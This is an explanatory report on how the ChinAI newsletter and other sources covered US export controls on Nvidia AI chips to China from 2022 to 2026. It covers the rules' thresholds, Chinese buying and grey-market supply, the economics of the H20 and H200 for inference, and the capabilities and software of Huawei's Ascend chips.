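# How the ChinAI Newsletter covered US chip export controls and China's response

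## What were the chip controls, and what kind of source is ChinAI?

ChinAI is a newsletter in which Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, translates Chinese writing about artificial intelligence into English. It has come out roughly weekly since 2018, and the *ChinAI Newsletter* archive had reached issue #361 by the start of June 2026. It regularly covers the US export controls that, since 2022, have required a licence to sell China the most powerful AI chips and the machines for making them. The controls target compute, the processing capacity a company needs for training (building a model from data) and inference (running the finished model for users). The American company Nvidia designs most of the chips at issue. Ding reads what the engineers, cloud companies and buyers affected by the rules have written about them, mostly in Chinese.

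### How Ding puts an issue together

Ding was born in Shanghai and grew up in Iowa City. As a master's student at Oxford, he interned at the Centre for the Governance of AI, where he worked on a report about China's AI development. In the McKinsey Global Institute interview *Forward Thinking on China and artificial intelligence with Jeffrey Ding*, he recalls finding a 500-page book on China's AI strategy, written by the tech company Tencent and a government-affiliated think tank, that few Western analysts had digested. He translated chapters and emailed them to colleagues, and these emails grew into the newsletter. According to his George Washington University profile, it has more than 12,000 subscribers.

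Ding describes the *ChinAI Newsletter* as a bet that, on many questions about Chinese AI, "the people with the most knowledge and insight are Chinese people themselves". He draws on government documents, think tanks, the traditional press and "self-media", meaning blogs and accounts run by individuals or small teams.

Issue #305 of ChinAI, *Computing Power Shifts in the AI Inference Era*, from the spring of 2025, follows the newsletter's usual format. It features a translated article from Qbit AI, a Chinese technology outlet, on why Chinese companies had suddenly begun buying the H20, an Nvidia chip they used to neglect. Ding briefly explains why he picked the article, then gives his takeaways with quotations, the full translation, and four links to other reading. He also links to the Chinese original, so readers who know Chinese can check the translation.

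The Qbit article relies heavily on an interview with Yao Xin, chief executive of PPIO, a cloud company that runs AI services across about 3,900 scattered computing nodes. Yao argued that inference was overtaking training, that it needs less powerful hardware, and that it suits distributed networks, which are what PPIO sells. Ding tells readers to "keep in mind his biases." He also cautions that some comparisons of Chinese chips with Nvidia's don't specify whether the test ran the full model from the Chinese lab DeepSeek or a distilled version, a smaller model trained to imitate it. So a performance figure in ChinAI may have gone from a tester to an executive to a reporter before Ding translated it. The figure is still the tester's claim, and neither it nor Ding's caution is independent confirmation.

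This kind of source is good evidence that a claim or an argument was circulating in China at a given time. After his first year of translating, Ding (2019) could point to Zhou Zhihua, who leads a laboratory at Nanjing University, arguing that researchers should stay away from human-level AI even if it is possible. One such text is enough to refute the idea that nobody in China worries about human-level AI, but it doesn't show how many people do. Ding told McKinsey Global Institute that he translates pieces he "really enjoyed reading that week", so counting ChinAI issues for and against some view of the controls would measure his taste as much as Chinese opinion.

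ChinAI's reliance on trade media narrows its view further. For issue #348, *China's Compute Year in Review*, Ding translated a retrospective by Yilun Liu of the outlet Leiphone, which recapped more than ten Leiphone articles from 2025. One newsroom's choices therefore shaped much of that issue's account of the year. Trade reporters can be critical: Liu's piece dismissed the "all-in-one" AI machines, heavily hyped at the start of 2025, as things of the past after four months. But their informants tend to have something to sell, and a company that had acquired restricted chips had good reason not to reveal how.

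### The letter and the rule of 2022

The first restriction came on 26 August 2022, when the US government told Nvidia by letter that it needed a licence, effective immediately, to export its A100 chip and the forthcoming H100 to China or Russia, according to the company statement quoted in Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Export Rules May Cost Nvidia $400 Million*. Both are data-centre chips suited to training large models. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler (2022) identified the legal instrument as an "is informed" letter, which is rarely used. It allows the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control office, to impose a licence requirement on a single company when it sees an unacceptable risk of military use.

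The letter also required a licence for any future Nvidia chip that roughly equalled the A100 in "both peak performance and chip-to-chip I/O performance", according to the filing quoted in Shacknews' *NVIDIA (NVDA) exports to China have new U.S. government-imposed license requirements*. Peak performance is how fast a chip calculates, and chip-to-chip I/O performance is how fast it exchanges data with neighbouring chips. A chip that fell short on either measure did not need a licence.

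On 7 October 2022 BIS replaced the letter to one company with a rule that applied to all companies. The best short guide to it is *Where the Chips Fall*, by Barath Harithas and Andreas Schumacher of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. The rule cut China off from the most advanced chips, the software and machinery for designing and making them at home, and the components for building that machinery. For processors, the chipmaking restrictions began at the 14/16-nanometre generation of manufacturing. China could still buy less advanced chips and tools, a policy Washington called "small yard, high fence".

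The rule kept the letter's double condition for chips and added numerical thresholds. It measured calculating speed by what the rules now call total processing performance (TPP), which is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers involved. The TPP threshold was 4,800. By Nvidia's specifications, an A100 does about 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 312 × 16 = 4,992. Multiplying by bit length keeps a chip from looking faster just because it handles shorter numbers. The A100 does twice as many 8-bit operations, 624 trillion a second, but its TPP is still 624 × 8 = 4,992.

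The second number was 600 gigabytes per second, for the speed of the links between chips. A large model is too big to train on one chip, so engineers spread the work over thousands, which must constantly exchange intermediate results. If the links are slow, even fast chips sit idle until the data arrives. BIS reasoned that without fast links, many good chips would still make a poor supercomputer.

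Nvidia responded by slowing the chips' links without reducing their computing speed. The A800 was an A100 with its links cut to 400 gigabytes per second, and the H800 was an H100 with its links cut to 300, by CSIS's figures. Both chips were above 4,800 on TPP, but they were legal because the rule restricted only chips that reached both thresholds.

### The updates of 2023 and 2024

In CSIS's reading, BIS had made two mistakes. It underestimated how much a buyer could do with large numbers of weaker chips, and it relied on link speed, which a manufacturer could understate or make adjustable after the sale. The update of 17 October 2023 dropped the link-speed test. That change was enough to bring the A800 and the H800 under the controls, because their TPP now counted regardless of link speed. Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, warned that if Nvidia redesigned a chip around a cut-off again,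 "I'm going to control it the very next day." The update also extended licence requirements to 43 more countries, to stop chips from reaching China through third parties.

The update replaced the link test with performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. This was meant to catch small, efficient chips that a buyer could combine. A data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more is controlled at any density. One with a TPP of at least 2,400 is controlled if its density is at least 1.6, and one with a TPP of at least 1,600 is controlled if its density is at least 3.2. CSIS simplifies this to a cut in the TPP threshold from 4,800 to 1,600, but a flat threshold of 1,600 would have covered the H20, which the update did not.

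Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, does about 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second. Its TPP is 148 × 16 = 2,368, just under the 2,400 threshold. Dividing that by the chip's area of about 814 square millimetres gives a density of 2.9, below the 3.2 threshold. Nvidia must have designed the chip to stay under both. Since the rule no longer counted link speed, Nvidia could give the H20 the same fast links as the H100.

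| Chip | 16-bit operations per second (trillions) | TPP | Link speed (GB/s) | Position under the US rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 600 | Licence needed from August 2022 |
| H100 | 989 | 15,824 | 900 | Licence needed from August 2022 |
| A800 | 312 | 4,992 | 400 | Free to sell until the October 2023 update |
| H800 | 989 | 15,824 | 300 | Free to sell until the October 2023 update |
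| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 900 | Licence needed from April 2025; sales cleared again in July 2025 |
| H200 | 989 | 15,824 | 900 | Case-by-case licences from January 2026 |

The Qbit article in issue #305 put the H20 at a tenth of the H100's performance, but the figure is closer to 15 percent on the measure used in the US rules. The article's larger point still holds, because inference depends heavily on how fast a chip can fetch data from memory, and the H20 has ample memory bandwidth. The 2023 thresholds did not count memory.

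In December 2024, BIS banned sales to China of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) from the HBM2E generation onwards. Advanced AI chips use HBM, which is made of layers of memory stacked vertically and placed right beside the processor. According to CSIS, it transfers 3.35 terabytes per second, more than a hundred times the 25 gigabytes per second of conventional memory. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron made practically all of it. The ban hurt Chinese chip designers, who had to buy the memory as a separate part, but it did not affect the H20, which Nvidia shipped with its memory already built in.

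The rest of the 2024 package dealt with chipmaking. BIS extended its controls to equipment built abroad with US technology, and it added 140 companies to the Entity List of firms that need a licence to receive US goods. It also told exporters to watch for restricted factories physically connected to unrestricted ones. CSIS describes a case at SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, where an overhead track carried silicon wafers between an advanced plant and an older one, so the two worked as a single factory.

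### Reversals since 2025

The Trump administration also restricted the H20 in April 2025, and Nvidia took a $5.5 billion charge for the lost sales (Fortune, 2025). The administration changed course three months later. Four days after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met the president, the company announced that it would resume applying for H20 licences, according to the research firm Rhodium Group. Beijing then barred China's major technology companies from buying Nvidia chips, which the newsletter's *High Stakes in the U.S.-China AI Chip Race* interpreted as a sign of confidence in Chinese semiconductors. In January 2026 Washington went further and opened case-by-case licensing for the H200, a chip with more than six times the H20's total processing performance (TPP).

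In July, a US official told Congress that H200 exports to China had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). By November, Beijing was the main obstacle. About 600,000 of the chips sat in Hong Kong because it was withholding approval for large-scale imports, although several big internet companies had received roughly 10,000 each. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips of the H200's generation in the quarter that ended on 25 October, then stopped shipping them. Its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, gave no reason, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Beijing's limits are selective. In September, its industry ministry signalled that it might let ByteDance and Alibaba buy Nvidia's RTX PRO 5500, a chip for professional computers, according to *China may let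 ByteDance, Alibaba buy new Nvidia chips* (2026).

The newest US rule, in force since 19 November 2026, concerns chips that never enter China. Chinese companies can rent computing power from data centres abroad. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that provides such companies with more than 12,000,000 TPP in total (about 2,400 A100s or 760 H200s). By 2 December, Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance were moving part of their 2027 Nvidia budgets to Chinese alternatives, according to the Reuters report quoted in Slashdot's *US Curbs Push Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance From Nvidia To Local Chips* (2026).

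## What did ChinAI's Chinese sources say about getting Nvidia chips?

### The first reactions, in autumn 2022

A few Chinese companies already owned large numbers of Nvidia chips when the export controls began. By mid-2022 the hedge fund High-Flyer, whose founder went on to start DeepSeek, had more than 10,000 A100s, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. Only four other companies in China, all major tech firms, had that many.

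The first public statements suggested that Chinese customers could easily cope with the restrictions. Caixin's *Nvidia Has ‘Alternatives’ to Restricted Chips for Chinese Market, Chief Says* (2022) reported Jensen Huang's claim that less advanced Nvidia chips would meet the needs of the "vast majority" of them. The state-owned Global Times quoted an industry delegate at a trade fair who thought Chinese chips could replace most of what Nvidia's did, but it was unclear which Nvidia chips the delegate meant, according to South China Morning Post's *Tech war*. Washington had also authorised Nvidia to fill A100 and H100 orders through its Hong Kong facility until 1 September 2023.

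The translated reactions to the October rule come from *China Responds to Chip Export Controls*, published by ChinaTalk, a separate newsletter from ChinAI. Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokesperson, accused Washington of abusing export controls to "wantonly hobble Chinese enterprises". The China Semiconductor Industry Association warned of uncertainty throughout the global supply chain. ChinaTalk found the official response muted, partly because the Communist Party's congress had just opened and nobody wanted to draw attention to a setback for one of the Party's main goals. Independent commentators spoke more openly about how much damage the rule could do.

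Semiconductor Bellweather, a popular account on the messaging app WeChat, gave the most practical advice. It argued that Chinese factories should go back to making older 90- and 55-nanometre chips, because the market for them was bigger than for 7-nanometre chips and Chinese machines could make them. It also wanted factories to expand quickly and keep working with Japan and Europe, whose interests differ from Washington's. The economist Larry Lang was more confident. He argued that China would win in the end because of its 73 percent share of the global market. One reader replied, "can our market produce technology?"

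The people ChinaTalk translated talked about making chips, and none of them discussed how an AI company might get an A100. Perhaps they didn't need to, because a legal substitute, the A800, appeared within weeks. The state weekly Beijing Review (2022) described it in November.

Readers can easily lose track of who is talking in translated material. ChinaTalk author Jordan Schneider had to explain in *Export Controls, Xi's S&T Dreams, and "Technological Vassaldom"* that the first dozen posts of a long thread about the rule were translated from a Chinese Twitter user, not his own analysis.

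### Panic buying in 2023

For the next year most of the buying was legal. ByteDance alone had ordered about $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips by mid-2023, roughly 100,000 chips, according to a Chinese trade report cited in Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance Has Gobbled Up $1 Billion of Nvidia GPUs for AI* (2023). Some were A100s ordered before the ban, and the rest were H800s. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Companies Spend $5 Billion on Nvidia GPUs for AI Projects* cites a Financial Times report that Chinese companies had ordered $5 billion worth of chips, mainly A800s. That would buy half a million chips at ByteDance's average price of $10,000. The research firm SemiAnalysis independently estimated that Nvidia had shipped "hundreds of thousands" of A800s and H800s.

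Nvidia's sales to China were more than $9 billion in the year to October 2023, Gregory Allen of CSIS told a US House committee. They were about $7 billion in 2021. China was therefore still buying Nvidia hardware in the first year of controls, but the $9 billion covers everything Nvidia sold there, so it can't be used to count AI chips.

Buyers who wanted the restricted chips themselves paid more. In June 2023 two vendors in Shenzhen offered reporters small numbers of A100s at $20,000 each, double the usual price, according to The Japan Times (2023).

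*Panic buying, speculative booms, and whack-a-mole* (Ding, 2024), ChinAI issue #255 of 26 February 2024, translated a Chinese article on how companies were getting high-end AI chips after the controls of August 2022 and October 2023. Ding's introduction begins in Hong Kong on 20 October 2023, three days after Washington announced the second round of controls. He writes that the "hottest betting action" in the city was on who would get 300 newly arrived servers, which had eight A100s each and were worth 800 million yuan in total.

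The lot contained 2,400 chips, at about 2.67 million yuan a server, or 333,000 yuan (roughly $46,000) per A100, including its share of the rest of the server. The vendors' price in June was less than half that, but it covered only the chips. The lot was also large, roughly equal to the licensing threshold in Washington's November 2026 rule on overseas data centres.

The October 2023 update cut off access to the A800 and the H800, which gave buyers a reason to compete for whatever was left. The new restrictions were due to start after 30 days, but the Biden administration brought them forward, according to The Decoder's *U.S. accelerates export ban on AI chips to China*, so buyers had less time than they expected.

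Companies further down the supply chain had little control over what they got. Hongxin, an electronics firm supplying servers for a 1 billion yuan data centre in north-western China, told investors that it did not deal directly with Nvidia. The South China Morning Post reported that Hongxin would have to use more Chinese chips if a complete ban came. Hongxin also sold servers with Chinese chips, and it told investors that stricter limits on Nvidia would leave more room in the market for them.

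Universities also bought chips, in much smaller amounts. Tsinghua University acquired about 80 A100s after the 2022 ban, and Chongqing University issued a public tender for one in December 2023 and had it by January, according to Reuters reporting summarised by Tech Wire Asia (2024). Many of these contracts required the supplier to deliver and install the chips before the university paid, so the supplier bore the risk of non-delivery.

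### How big was the unofficial market?

Nobody has a good count of the restricted chips reaching China. GZERO Media reported that some vendors claimed to be moving hundreds or thousands of them, but vendors have an obvious reason to exaggerate. C4ADS (2026), a research group that works from trade and procurement records, identified 50 diverted shipments between 2023 and 2025, worth about $13.4 million in total. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted chips in the seven months to January 2026. These figures are minimums, because undeclared sales leave no record. They are still tiny compared with the billions that Chinese companies spent legally, and the Hong Kong servers in issue #255 would have cost about eight times as much as all 50 shipments. In ChinAI's issue of 5 August 2024, Ding also linked to an outside investigation of smugglers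 and front companies.

By then, renting an A100 had become much cheaper. In September 2024, four small Chinese cloud companies were renting out servers with eight A100s for about $6 an hour, according to a Financial Times report summarised in TrendForce's *China Bypasses Restrictions to Acquire NVIDIA Chips* (2024). The same setup cost about $10 an hour in the United States. In *When banned US chips are cheaper in China*, GZERO Media took this as a sign of how many chips were reaching China.

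The rent also suggests that some people had paid far too much. At the Hong Kong price of October 2023, a server cost about $365,000. An owner renting it out day and night at $6 an hour would need almost seven years to earn that back, before paying for electricity. So either these four companies had bought much more cheaply or they were losing money. An article reposted on europe.pub describes the same downturn from a trader's side. Single H100s had sold for up to 200,000 yuan at the height of demand, but data-centre projects then ran short of investors and began selling off surplus chips, until "everyone is selling, but few are buying". One trader's impression is weak evidence on its own, but it fits the rental prices and the "speculative booms" in Ding's title.

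### Why companies rushed to buy the H20

The market changed again in early 2025, when DeepSeek's success made Chinese companies want to run its models for their own customers. A Qbit AI article translated in ChinAI issue #305 reported that Tencent had ordered between 100,000 and 200,000 H20s. Chinese buyers had at first been unenthusiastic about the H20. Another article, translated by ChinaTalk, has a section on Nvidia's China-only chips headed "The 'Special Supply' Isn't Well-Received".

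On paper, the H20 is much weaker than the H100. By the US government's measure, Tencent's whole order was equivalent to at most 15,000 to 30,000 H100s. Qbit put the H20's performance at a tenth of the H100's, which would make the order equivalent to even fewer. Qbit still called the H20 "more than enough for inference", with enough memory bandwidth for large models and a lower price.

The reason is that a language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the chip has to fetch the model's parameters (the numbers fixed during training) from memory and do about two operations with each one. A model with 32 billion parameters at two bytes each takes up 64 gigabytes. According to Nvidia's specifications, the H20 reads 4 terabytes a second, so fetching the parameters takes 16 milliseconds. The 64 billion operations take only about 0.4 milliseconds, so the chip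 spends nearly all its time waiting for data.

An H100 calculates almost seven times as fast as the weaker chip, but its memory delivers only 3.35 terabytes a second. With one user, it takes about 19 milliseconds to generate the same token, slightly longer than the weaker chip takes.

This advantage goes away as more people use the chip at once. The chip can apply each parameter it fetches to every user's request, so fetching time stays roughly constant while calculating time grows. Ignoring the extra memory that each conversation needs, the two times become equal at about 37 simultaneous users on an H20 and 295 on an H100. Long prompts also favour the H100, because a chip processes all the tokens of a prompt together. Qbit's "more than enough" is therefore fair for a moderate load but too generous for a busy service that puts as many users as possible on each chip.

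In training, developers feed in huge amounts of text at once, so the chip uses each parameter thousands of times after fetching it. The chip's calculating speed therefore determines how fast training runs, and a company would need almost seven H20s to match one H100.

Memory size probably matters here as well as memory speed. DeepSeek's R1 model has 671 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, so it takes up 671 gigabytes. A standard server has eight chips, which together hold 768 gigabytes if they are H20s and 640 if they are H100s. The full model therefore fits on one server of H20s but not on one of H100s, even though the H100 is the stronger chip. This partly explains why DeepSeek in particular set off a rush for H20s.

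Inference also needs smaller clusters than training. The chips in a training run have to keep exchanging results, but a finished model can run as many independent copies, each on one server or a few. Commenting on the article, Ding wrote that "this is not a race to trillion-dollar clusters".

The article then concludes that if copies can run separately, they can also run in different cities, as they do on the PPIO network. This conclusion suits its main interviewee, PPIO's Yao Xin. Qbit reported that PPIO kept its DeepSeek service for businesses available 99.9 percent of the time over Chinese New Year, and that its platform handled more than 130 billion tokens a day. That averages fewer than 400 tokens a second for each of its 3,900 nodes, which modest hardware can manage. Yao also compared his network to DeepSeek's own design, which divides a model into "experts" and gives the popular ones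 more computing power. The comparison is loose because DeepSeek places its experts on servers joined by fast links inside a data centre, whereas PPIO's nodes are scattered across the country.

Ding warned readers about Yao's biases and pointed out that Alibaba distributes its models through its own data centres. The case for the H20 as an inference chip follows from its specifications and doesn't depend on Yao. Yao's case for scattered networks is much weaker, and Tencent's huge order is little evidence that small providers were taking over.

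After Beijing cited data security and effectively stopped companies from buying the H20 later in 2025, demand moved to second-hand A100s and H100s, which refurbishers rebuilt into inference machines, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese firms turn to used Nvidia GPUs following Beijing H20 crackdown*.

### How scarce was compute in 2026?

Prices rose sharply in the first half of 2026, as demand grew and better enforcement cut unofficial supply. The Next Web's *Nvidia B300 servers sell for $1 million in China* (2026) connects the rise partly to the arrest of a co-founder of Supermicro, an American server maker. Reuters' sources said, in a report carried by The Standard, that many Chinese tech companies were also avoiding owning such servers directly for fear of US sanctions. Even the A100 became expensive again, according to Tom's Hardware's *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake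 of smuggling crackdown*.

| Date | Hardware | Price in yuan | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Server with eight A100s, Hong Kong | about 2,670,000 | Ding |
| Late 2025 | A100 server | about 200,000 | Tom's Hardware |
| Mid-2026 | A100 server | up to 600,000 | Tom's Hardware |
| Late 2025 | B300 server | about 4,000,000 | The Next Web |
| April 2026 | B300 server | about 7,000,000 | The Next Web |

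Even after tripling, the price of an A100 server in mid-2026 was less than a quarter of what it was during the panic of 2023, if these servers are comparable. The servers' age explains part of the drop. The shortage was worst for newer hardware, where B300 servers sold for nearly double their US list price of about $550,000.

Chinese chips did not fill the gap. Liang (2026) reported in *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China, but Nvidia's H200 supply gap* that Huawei's Ascend 910C had sold out by late August. China Money Network's *China’s Struggle to Reduce Dependency on Nvidia Amid AI Chip Shortage* (2026) estimates domestic supply for 2026 at 3.5 million AI chips and demand at more than 5 million. These figures are rough at best, since they come from a careless summary that also dates a forecast of future demand to 2023. They also count weak and strong chips alike.

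Beijing made the shortage worse. Washington had allowed some Chinese companies up to 100,000 H200s each, but most of each allowance had to stay outside the mainland, according to James (2026) in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. China's planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, reviewed every server order individually, according to TechRepublic's *ByteDance, Tencent Receive 20,000 Nvidia H200 Shipments Under Relaxed Beijing Rules*.

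Alvin Wang Graylin returned from the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July with a calmer view. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, a collection of conference reports (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), he wrote that scarcity was now "a managed condition rather than a crisis". He said Chinese labs still wanted better chips and were spending a lot of engineering time adapting their models to domestic ones, but had reorganised to cope with the shortage, partly by training their most advanced models on recent Nvidia hardware abroad.

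In November, Washington restricted the supply of computing power from overseas data centres, which provided about 30 percent of Chinese firms' AI computing power, according to an analyst quoted in *Jensen Huang is back, but China's AI chip crunch is far from over* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026). The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had expected this overseas capacity to grow from the equivalent of about one million H100s at the end of 2026 to 2.8 million a year later. An H200 calculates as fast as an H100, so the roughly 600,000 H200s that Beijing was keeping in Hong Kong would have replaced more than half of the overseas capacity expected at the end of 2026.

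The rule's effects showed within days. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors that it "sets everyone back in China" and could delay a future version of the company's Hunyuan model. Bankers paused work on a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre meant to serve ByteDance, and at least two of Nvidia's server partners suspended deliveries in South-east Asia. In China, SMIC's factories were running at 98 percent of capacity, and buyers such as DeepSeek faced waits of more than a year for the latest chips. Benjamin Ho, a strategist at Maybank, told Kok and colleagues that Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba would cope best because they had invested early in their own data centres. Start-ups such as Moonshot AI and MiniMax would have to rent from their rivals.

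## What did ChinAI report about Huawei Ascend and other Chinese chips?

### What Chinese labs trained on before the controls

Chinese labs trained most of their early large models on Nvidia chips, which they could still buy freely. In *Recent Trends in China's Large Language Model Landscape* (2023), Ding and the political scientist Jenny Xiao studied 26 language and multimodal models that Chinese developers released between 2020 and 2022, choosing the most significant by size and training compute. They compiled the hardware each developer reported and interviewed researchers at leading labs. Nvidia's V100 and A100 were the most popular chips, and only three of the 26 models were explicitly trained without Nvidia hardware.

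Two of the three were trained on Ascend, Huawei's line of AI chips. Huawei and its partners trained PanGu-α on 2,048 Ascend 910s, and the Chinese Academy of Sciences used Ascend chips for Zidong Taichu. The third, BaGuaLu, ran on a Chinese Sunway supercomputer with rather dated 14-nanometre processors. Baidu's ERNIE 3.0 Titan used both Nvidia and Ascend chips. The real number may be a little higher, because about a quarter of the entries don't identify the chip's maker.

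PanGu-α was bigger than OpenAI's GPT-3, but Huawei's team stopped training after 40 billion tokens, having used about a fifth of GPT-3's compute. Ding and Xiao took this as a sign that compute was limited. Alibaba also cut a planned 120-day run on Nvidia A100s to 35 days, so stopping early doesn't show that Ascend was a bad chip.

Chinese developers still preferred Nvidia after the first controls. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI models and hardware, looked at 130 Chinese language models from 2017 to 2024 and found in July 2025 that developers had trained more than 90 percent of them on Western hardware.

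### Could Chinese chips run DeepSeek?

In January 2025 Ding translated an article headlined "A cruel reality for Chinese AI chip companies" for issue #295. DeepSeek released its R1 model a week later, and issue #303, of 10 March, covered whether Chinese AI chips could run it. *For some Chinese chips, "no end in sight"* (Bao, 2025), translated in that issue, reports that nearly 20 Chinese chip companies rushed to announce that they supported DeepSeek. Half a month later, only Huawei, Cambricon, Moore Threads and Baidu's Kunlun had announced support for the full model. *Chinese AI chipmakers race to support DeepSeek* (Liang and Hsiao) lists the same four, but both reports depend on what the companies chose to announce.

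The other companies were running distilled versions, which DeepSeek had made by further training existing open models, Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama, on R1's answers. These versions have between 1.5 and 70 billion parameters. A company whose chip already ran Qwen had very little left to do, and some finished in a few hours.

The full DeepSeek model is much harder to run than a distilled one. A distilled model with 7 billion parameters needs only 14 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter and fits on a single card, but companies usually had to split the 671-gigabyte full model across servers. An engineer whom Bao calls Jack said that Chinese companies had no equivalent of NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection between chips, and relied on slower networks. DeepSeek's design makes the resulting delays worse. A router inside the model sends each token to a few of its "experts", and the choice varies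 by token, so engineers can't plan the traffic in advance.

The chips also lacked FP8, the 8-bit number format in which DeepSeek had trained much of the model. Nvidia has supported it since the H100 in 2022, but even the Chinese chips launched in 2024 did not. Storing the parameters in 16 bits instead doubles the model to 1,342 gigabytes, so it needs more cards and sends more traffic over the slow connections. Another of Bao's informants, who had worked in the industry for over 20 years, thought the missing format showed that many people who make AI chips in China "do not understand AI".

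The leading Chinese companies were getting 10 tokens a second from the full model, using 16 cards with 8-bit integers or 32 cards with 16-bit numbers. That was too slow for comfortable reading, since people normally read at about 20 tokens a second. The companies hoped to reach 25 tokens a second, which Bao put at about a quarter of an H100's performance, so their current speed was about a tenth.

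Bao's named informants all use pseudonyms, so nobody can check who they are. Still, they were criticising their own industry, which makes them more believable than the companies' announcements. Several chip companies were preparing to list on the stock market, and Jack thought running the full model would help them. The companies therefore had an obvious reason to announce "support for DeepSeek" without saying which version they meant.

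### Is the Ascend 910C 60 percent as good as an H100?

Two weeks later, ChinAI issue #305 included a much more favorable figure. Yao Xin, the cloud executive whose biases Ding had flagged, told Qbit AI that Huawei's Ascend 910C reached 60 percent of an H100's inference performance in tests by DeepSeek's researchers. Ding added his caution about full and distilled models directly after the claim.

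Sixty percent of an H100's performance would be a reasonable result for a 16-bit model that fits on one card, after some losses to immature software. According to SemiAnalysis, a system of 384 Ascend 910C chips performs 300,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second, or about 781 trillion per chip, which is 79 percent of an H100's rate. The 910C's memory delivers about 3.2 terabytes a second, 96 percent of an H100's.

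The full DeepSeek model is different because it uses FP8, an 8-bit number format. An H100 does about 1,979 trillion FP8 operations a second, while a 910C working in 16 bits does 781 trillion, or 39 percent as many. The 910C also has to fetch twice as much data for every token, which cuts its effective memory speed to 48 percent of the H100's. Both figures are below Yao's 60 percent, even before counting any delay between servers. Engineers can recover much of the loss by converting the model to 8-bit integers, but that takes extra work and can make its answers less accurate. Without knowing which model the researchers ran, and in which number format, a reader can't tell whether the 60 percent figure applies to the 910C generally or only when it runs small models.

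Huawei has since dealt with both weaknesses that Bao's engineers described. Its CloudMatrix 384, introduced later in 2025, joins 384 910Cs across 16 racks with fast optical links. Each 910C has about a third of the computing power of an Nvidia Blackwell chip, but the system has more than five times as many chips as Nvidia's 72-chip rack, so its total computing power is almost double. The Ascend 950, Huawei's main AI chip of 2026, handles FP8 directly.

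| Chip | TPP | Share of H100's TPP | Memory speed (TB/s) | FP8 | Estimated Huawei output, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,824 | 100% | 3.35 | Yes | – |
| H20 | 2,368 | 15% | 4.0 | Yes | – |
| Ascend 910C | about 12,500 | 79% | 3.2 | No | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950PR | about 8,000 | 51% | 1.6 | Yes | 750,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | about 8,000 | 51% | 4.0 | Yes | 320,000 |

The Ascend and output figures come from Epoch AI's 2026 analysis of Huawei, except the 910C's TPP, which is calculated from SemiAnalysis's figure for the whole system. Epoch AI calls the 950 Huawei's most powerful chip and says it is half as powerful as an H100. But the 950 is weaker than the 910C by the US government's measure. It's faster only for models in 8-bit or shorter formats, though the models that matter most to Huawei's customers now use those formats.

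Epoch AI attributes the step back to manufacturing. The Taiwanese company TSMC reportedly made many of the 910C's processor dies (the pieces of silicon that do the calculating), while the 950 depends far more on SMIC, whose process is less mature. Defects fall evenly across a silicon wafer, so a large die is more likely to contain one. For example, if a process left 0.2 defects per square centimetre, about 26 percent of dies the size of the 910C's (665 square millimetres) would have no defects, compared with 45 percent of dies the size of the 950's (400 square millimetres). Huawei seems to have given up some speed to get more working chips.

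TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) was more pessimistic, concluding in March that SMIC's newest process, N+3, could make phone chips but would yield too few good AI chips to be viable. According to Epoch AI, the 950 uses this same process, and the 950PR was already in mass production early in the year. Both accounts can be true if Huawei is willing to discard a lot of defective chips.

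Nvidia's B300 does 6.75 times as many 4-bit operations a second as Huawei's Ascend 950, and Epoch AI expects the gap between the two companies' best chips to reach 17.5 times in 2027. But if a 950DT costs $20,000, as Epoch AI assumes, and a B300 costs $40,000, both offer the same memory speed per dollar. At those prices, the Ascend is a sensible purchase for inference with few simultaneous users, where memory is the bottleneck.

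### Why the software matters as much as the chip

Most AI developers write their models in PyTorch, a free programming framework that breaks a model into operations such as multiplying two tables of numbers. For each operation, the chip runs a kernel, a small program tuned to that type of hardware. CUDA is Nvidia's collection of kernels and tools for writing new ones. Huawei released its counterpart, CANN, in 2018, and Epoch AI judges that it is still years behind CUDA.

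ChinaTalk's *Can Huawei Take On Nvidia's CUDA?* describes two ways around CUDA that Huawei offers. One is torch_npu, an adapter that lets PyTorch send operations to an Ascend chip. The other is ONNX, an open file format that lets a company train a model on Nvidia hardware and then run it on Huawei's.

Moving a standard model to Ascend may take little more than installing the adapter. It is harder for frontier labs, which write their own CUDA kernels to get more out of each chip. Those kernels don't run on Ascend, so engineers have to rewrite them, check that the results still match, and tune them again. With earlier large models, Jack's company solved the connections between servers but found it very hard to make the models run fast. According to Epoch AI, the choice of inference software alone can change the speed more than tenfold on identical hardware. A gap that large would far outweigh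 the difference between a 910C and an H100.

Training tolerates faults less well than inference because a single fault can stop a whole run. DeepSeek tried to train R2, its planned successor to R1, on Ascend chips, but reportedly gave up because of unstable performance, slow connections between chips and the limits of CANN, according to Tom's Hardware's *Fragmented ecosystems and limited supply*. Huawei had sent engineers to help, but they couldn't complete a training run either, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia.

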